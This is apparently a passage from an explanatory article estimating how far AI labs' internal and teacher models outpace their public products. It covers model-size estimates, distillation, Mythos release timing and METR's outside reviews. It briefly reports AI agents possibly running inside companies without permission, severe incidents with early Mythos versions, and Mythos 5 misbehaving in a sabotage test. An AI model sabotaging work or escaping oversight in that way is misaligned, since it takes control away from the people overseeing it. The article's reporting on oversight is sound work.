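The two methods also disagree about GPT-4o. Estimates from price and speed put it at about an eighth the size of GPT-4, while the first version of Li's factual-recall estimates put it at 720 billion parameters and GPT-4 at 670 billion. The error ranges are wide enough that GPT-4o could still have been several times smaller. But Romero's argument for a hidden GPT-5 began with the claim that GPT-4o was smaller than GPT-4, and the recall scores don't support that claim.

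### The memory of the chips

The third approach starts with the chips. One independent analyst has estimated how large a model each generation of Nvidia hardware could serve at a reasonable speed. The estimates are inferences from public specifications and reports about data centres.

The analyst reserves half of the chips' memory for conversations, stores parameters at 4 bits each, and wants each user to get 80 tokens a second. If guessing ahead yields three tokens per pass, each pass through the model can take up to 37.5 milliseconds. If one machine takes T milliseconds to read its whole memory, a pass through a chain of N machines takes at least (N + 1)T/2 milliseconds, with NT/2 spent reading the parameters and T/2 reading the stored conversations.

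| Nvidia system | T (milliseconds) | Machines in the chain | Largest model (total parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 20 | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 30 | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 24 | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 36 | 1 | 20 trillion |

The analyst compares these limits with the model size that would make the best use of a lab's training compute. A training run for a 2024 model might have used 2 × 10²⁶ operations. With 120 training tokens per active parameter and eight stored parameters per active one, the ideal model would have had about 4.2 trillion parameters, more than three times what the servers of the time could run at the target speed. For 2026, the corresponding figures are 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations and about 10 trillion parameters, and a model of that size fits easily on the newer racks.

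Labs could have avoided the 2024 limit by training a smaller model on more text. Google and Anthropic have also used non-Nvidia chips, which have different limits.

The analyst guesses that Claude Opus 4 has about 3 trillion parameters, GPT-5 has 0.3 to 0.9 trillion, GPT-5.5 has 6 to 7 trillion and Mythos has around 10 trillion. These guesses depend heavily on the ratio of stored to active parameters, which is 27 for Kimi K3 rather than eight. At a ratio of 30, which the analyst expects only in later models, the compute for 2026 would suit a model with almost 30 trillion parameters. The guesses also assume that labs build models to suit their chips, so they aren't evidence that a lab sells a smaller model than its chips allow.

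### What an estimate can reveal about a teacher

Combining the methods avoids that circularity. Even the top of Li's revised range for GPT-5.5, 15.1 trillion parameters, is below the 27 trillion that two GB200 racks could serve. OpenAI could probably have served a larger model, but that doesn't mean it had trained one. It may have lacked the training compute or preferred a cheaper product. Similarly, Li's first version estimated that Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model, had 65 billion parameters, but a small estimate doesn't show whether the model had a hidden teacher, a teacher on sale or none.

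Distillation also makes the estimates harder to interpret. Students often don't learn their teacher's rare facts, so a student's recall is weak evidence of its teacher's size. One reader of Sturgeon and Chan's post asked whether distilled models might look larger than they are, and another replied that a small model can't store more facts just because a large one taught it. Estimates based on recall may also be too low for future models if labs stop using training compute on obscure facts that few customers need.

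Li also describes a test that might identify a teacher more directly. Models trained separately almost never give the same wrong answer to a question about an obscure fact, but related models often do. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched several other companies' models 36 to 50 percent of the time, which Li interprets as a sign that it was trained on text from a mixture of models. Sturgeon and Chan warn that comparisons between companies may partly reflect how the grading treats different writing styles. The test also needs answers from both models, so outsiders can't use it on a teacher that the lab hasn't released.

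## How far public models understate what labs have

People inside an AI lab can be ahead of its customers in three ways. They may work with a teacher model that is better than the student model the lab sells (the teacher-student gap). They may already have the next product before its release (the release lag). They can also give a model far more computing power for each answer than most customers would pay for. These leads overlap, so the same one can easily be counted twice.

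### Measuring each lead

To measure a teacher-student gap, a tester has to run both models on the same tests, with the same limits on tokens and tools. Outsiders can do this when the teacher is public, as with DeepSeek-R1. Otherwise they depend on the developer. Calculating release lag requires only the date staff first got the model and the date of its public release, but the first date usually stays private.

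To measure the value of extra computing, a tester runs one model at larger and larger budgets and records how the score rises. The simplest way to spend the budget is to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and something can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 5 percent, 14 attempts give a 51 percent chance of success and 100 attempts give more than 99 percent.

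Repeated attempts help less on real tasks, because a model often fails at the same ones every time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, looked at software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. An agent running on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Further attempts would help mainly with the inconsistent third, so they might raise the success rate from around a half to two thirds. A lab with a very large budget could probably do better, because METR normally makes only six runs per task, and a model with a 10 percent chance of success on a task would fail all six about half the time.

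It is uncertain how much more computing labs use than the public does. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public. Wildeford doesn't explain the number, and he may mean a company's total use rather than the computing behind one answer. Customers can also buy more attempts, so this lead depends more on budget than on access.

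A lab could also create a gap between teacher and student without a hidden model. It could run a model it already sells with much more computation per answer than customers use, then train a student on the results. When Latent Space asked Jeff Dean whether Google was distilling from a hidden Ultra, he mentioned "inference time scaling", which means using more computation on each answer, as another way to improve a model's capabilities.

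The table shows how double counting happens, using invented scores on a single test.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Model on sale | 65 |
| New student, finished but not yet on sale | 74 |
| The new student's teacher | 80 |
| The same teacher with a very large budget per answer | 88 |

The lab's full lead of 23 points consists of 9 from release lag, 6 from the teacher-student gap and 8 from extra computing. An outsider who hears about the teacher will probably compare it with the model on sale and call the 15-point difference the teacher-student gap. Adding 9 points for release lag would then count the unreleased student's improvement twice. If the lab plans to sell the teacher itself, all 15 points are release lag.

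The split also depends on the order of the comparisons. Extra attempts might add 8 points to the teacher's score but 12 to the weaker model's, because the weaker model has more mistakes to correct.

### Claude Mythos, from staff use to general sale

Anthropic has published enough dates to work out the release lag for its Mythos class. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says staff got "the first early version" on February 24, 2026. Before that, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before.

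| Date (2026) | Event | Days after staff got Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 goes on sale | −19 |
| February 24 | Staff get an early version of Mythos Preview | 0 |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the Preview and gives it to selected partners | 42 |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 goes on general sale | 105 |

The release lag was therefore 105 days. The 42 days before the announcement match the "at least six weeks" given by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Their paper, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, says that labs usually use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release.

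The risk of misuse explains a large part of this lag. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company writes that it decided against general release "largely" because of these abilities, and that its safety policy didn't require the decision. Leaked Anthropic drafts show that the cost of serving the model also mattered, but nobody outside the company can say how many of the 105 days were due to cost.

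For some kinds of work, the lag continued after June. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because its safeguards pass those requests to the older model. Programmers could buy roughly what Anthropic's staff had been using since February, but security researchers needed special access.

The size of the lead is a separate question from how long it lasted. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon. It estimates how long a human expert takes to do each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 80 percent. METR also publishes a 50 percent horizon, but on the day it added Mythos Preview, it began warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

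The 80 percent figures in circulation are 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 and 186 minutes for an early version of Mythos Preview. The ratio is 2.66, which is 1.41 doublings, so the lead in months is

log₂(186 / 70) × doubling time = 1.41 × doubling time

The answer depends on what pace of progress we treat as normal. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR earlier estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, but newer data show them growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. Both rates are for the 50 percent horizon, but METR finds that the trends for the two horizons are very similar. The table also includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a reported horizon of 90 minutes, because customers weren't limited to Anthropic's models.

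| Doubling time | Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 | Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 9.9 months | 7.3 months |
| 3.6 months | 5.1 months | 3.8 months |

In late February, Anthropic's staff had a model roughly five to ten months of ordinary progress ahead of the company's best product, which was less than three weeks old. The public waited three and a half months for something comparable. The lead and the wait describe the same model, so adding them together would be a mistake. Opus 4.6 went on sale before staff had Mythos, so as far as anyone outside knows, none of the lead was a gap between a teacher model and a student trained from it.

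METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR has found that agents do worse on messier problems. A lead of several months on these tasks could be larger or smaller on a real codebase.

### Reasons to think the gap is small

Dean's interview with Latent Space is the best evidence from a developer that student models stay close to their teachers in capability. He said that distillation gets a small model "very close" to the largest, and that for several generations Google had made each new Flash "as good or even substantially better" than the previous Pro and meant to continue.

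The comparison between Flash and Pro is useful for buyers. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out on February 19, 2026, and Gemini 3.5 Flash three months later. If the pattern held, an ability that needed a Pro model in February was available in a cheaper one by May. But the new Flash benefited from what Google learned in between, and possibly from a newer teacher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the teacher-student gap. It also covers only released products, and would look the same if Google had a much stronger internal model the whole time.

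"Very close" also depends on the test. In the same interview, Dean said that a good benchmark starts with scores of 10 to 30 percent and stops being informative at around 95. Two models that score 94 and 96 on an old test look almost equal but may differ widely on a harder one. Google therefore relies on internal benchmarks that it keeps out of the training data. When a host asked why Google would keep improving Pro once Flash was good enough for most people, Dean answered that people ask for harder things as models improve. The coding tasks he gave Google's models had gone from simple to much more complicated in a year. The difference between a teacher and its student probably matters most on tasks that people have just begun to try.

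Competition also limits the gap between a lab's internal models and the best models any company sells. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote at the start of April 2026 that Anthropic's best public models might be more useful for engineering than OpenAI's best internal ones.

### Reasons to think it is larger

In experiments with open models, student models often miss their teacher's rare facts and have trouble learning very long tasks. A lab's internal teacher would be furthest ahead of the public model in those areas, and a short benchmark would show little of that lead.

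Developers have also said they have stronger models. Altman did so in August 2025, and Anthropic gave more detail a year later in a risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes two internal models from Anthropic's report. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't expect to use it widely even inside the company. Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", and Anthropic had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

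Model 2's lead over public models probably didn't last long, though "somewhat" is hard to convert into months. The report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15. By about the end of September, the company was selling Claude Opus 5.5, which beats even Mythos 5.1 on nearly every measure Anthropic has published. That suggests a lead of two or three months, unless Model 2 was much better than "somewhat" implies. Model 2's existence also doesn't show that Anthropic kept a giant model to train smaller ones, since Model 2 may be no larger than Mythos 5 and may never have been used to train a product.

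Including internal models can also change estimates of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise the same rate as before. He reports that including recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's current pace from about 1.7 times its earlier pace to about 1.9 times. This difference is well within the estimates' uncertainty, so it is weak evidence by itself.

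When progress is faster, the same release lag leaves public models further behind what labs have. If staff had a model 105 days before the public did, their lead would represent about three and a half months of progress at the earlier pace, but 1.9 times as much at the faster pace, or more than six and a half months of progress at the earlier one.

### What outside reviewers have seen

METR has seen more of the labs' internal models than any other outside group that has published its findings. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored those models. METR assessed whether AI agents inside a company could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that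 they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't yet make such an operation hard to shut down.

The companies couldn't veto the report, but each could withdraw at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Companies could also redact non-public information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it writes that none of the others were important.

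METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities, so the report is a poor source for measuring the gap. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary of the full text, states that none of the internal models METR received was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of May 19.

A model can be "publicly documented" without being publicly available. Mythos Preview counted as documented because it had a long system card by then, although only selected organisations could use it. The finding is good evidence that the four companies weren't hiding something far beyond Mythos in February and March, but their staff could still have been using much more capable models than the public could buy.

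METR has looked at Anthropic more closely than at the others. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and could compare the unredacted version with the public one. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another of Anthropic's risk reports didn't adequately support its claims about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and the breadth and framing of the questions. Staff who use an internal model every day may still misjudge how much it helps them.

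The most detailed review took place between August 12 and October 29. METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic showed METR the figures an outsider would need to measure all three leads: the training compute it used, its internal models' benchmark scores and its forecasts for a future model.

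In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that redactions existed, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

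In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, thought this more likely too high than too low, and added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two overall. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close to two Anthropic thought the speedup was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

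### Published estimates

Most published estimates of the gap concern Mythos, because Anthropic released so much information about it. Before Anthropic announced Mythos, Greenblatt estimated that the best public models had an 80 percent time horizon of a bit over an hour and guessed that the best internal ones were a bit below two hours. He was about right on the public models, but too low on the internal ones if the reported 186 minutes for Mythos Preview is correct.

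After the announcement, Greenblatt estimated that Mythos Preview was about eight months of progress ahead of Opus 4.6. He based about six of those months on a chart of Anthropic's index of ability in the system card. On that chart, the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 70 percent as large as the rise from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, which took eight and a half months. He used his own judgment to add the other two months, for improvements he thought benchmarks had missed.

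In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gets a similar figure from Anthropic's index, about six months of progress in two months. But he also reports that outside estimates of Mythos's score on Epoch AI's index put it roughly on trend. The two indexes combine different tests, so how unusual the lead looks depends on which one a reader uses.

| Source of estimate | Date (2026) | Models compared | Method | Lead |
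|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | February | Google's largest model and its students | Statement without scores | "Very close" |
| Greenblatt | Start of April | Best internal and best public models | Guess at 80% time horizons | Just under 2 hours, compared with just over 1 |
| Greenblatt | April, after the announcement | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's index and judgment | About 8 months |
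| Todd | After the announcement | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's index | About 6 months |
| METR's time horizons | May | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | Conversion at two doubling times | 5 to 10 months |
| Anthropic | August | Model 2 and Mythos 5 | Developer's statement | "Somewhat more capable" |

The estimates for Mythos agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Greenblatt and Todd both used Anthropic's index, and METR's tasks resemble some of the tests that index is based on. Mythos is also a poor guide to the usual gap, because Anthropic calls it a larger jump than most previous releases and held it back largely because of its hacking abilities. Google's staff had Gemini 4 Argon for at least a few weeks before its release, which may be closer to normal.

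These figures describe the gap at one moment. Releasing a model doesn't close the gap for good, because the lab's staff may already have a newer one. Anthropic had Model 2 by July 15, 36 days after it put Fable 5 on sale.

### Tests that miss the strongest model

Outside testers mostly work with models that are already on sale. METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. It added Mythos Preview on May 8, 73 days after Anthropic's staff first used a version of it. Anyone who used the list in April to judge what AI could do inside a lab would have seen Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not Mythos Preview.

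A developer's own reports can have the same problem. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report discussed no model more capable than Opus 4.6, although staff began using Mythos that month. Under its policy, Anthropic includes an internal model only when it judges that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. It publishes these reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If a model goes on general sale 105 days after staff first use it, both events could fall between two reports.

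Testing a student is not a good substitute for testing its teacher. The student may have learned little about dangerous subjects that depend on rare facts, or about how to do dangerous tasks that take days. Their behaviour can also differ. In the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage test, Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 5. Whether or not Opus 5 learned from a Mythos model, testing only Opus 5 would not have shown how Mythos 5 behaved.

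Even a test of the internal model can come too early to reveal its most concerning behaviours. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the think tank IST points out that Mythos Preview's emerged only after the 24-hour review, while Anthropic was monitoring its staff's use of the model. The company had worried most about long tasks across many connected systems, which are hard to reproduce in a day of testing. Nearly all the severe incidents involved early versions, well before the model had customers, so they mainly put Anthropic and anyone its agents could reach at risk.

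### What a lab would have to disclose

A lab could reveal a hidden teacher, or rule one out, by publishing a few facts about each product:

- the date on which staff first used the model, along with the date it went on sale
- the names of the models that wrote or scored its training data, and whether customers can use them
- the scores of the lab's strongest internal model on the same tests, both at a customer's usual budget per answer and at a much larger one
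- the reason for withholding any stronger model, and when the lab made that decision

Anthropic has published the date internal access to Mythos Preview began, and a chart in *When AI builds itself* marks the start of internal access separately from the release. It is much vaguer about teacher models, listing "synthetic data generated by other models" for both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 without naming any of them. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence doesn't justify keeping dates or teachers' names secret, because competitors could learn rather little from them compared with a training recipe.

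METR's proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, is mostly about other evidence, such as incidents with internal agents and how much AI speeds up research. But METR also wants outside assessments at regular intervals instead of before each launch. If assessors asked for the lab's most capable model each time, they would see a teacher model even if the lab never intended to sell it.

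Current laws require only limited disclosure about models kept inside labs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must also send summaries of any assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see them. Developers have to publish a report on a particular model only when they make that model available to others. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Maheshwari and colleagues discuss both laws as rules that bear on internal use. Neither law requires a developer to name the models it used to train its products.

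No US federal framework requires companies to accept independent assessments of their internal models, as the advocacy group Secure AI Now points out in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Behemoth, the largest teacher any developer has described in detail, would have taken about half that many.
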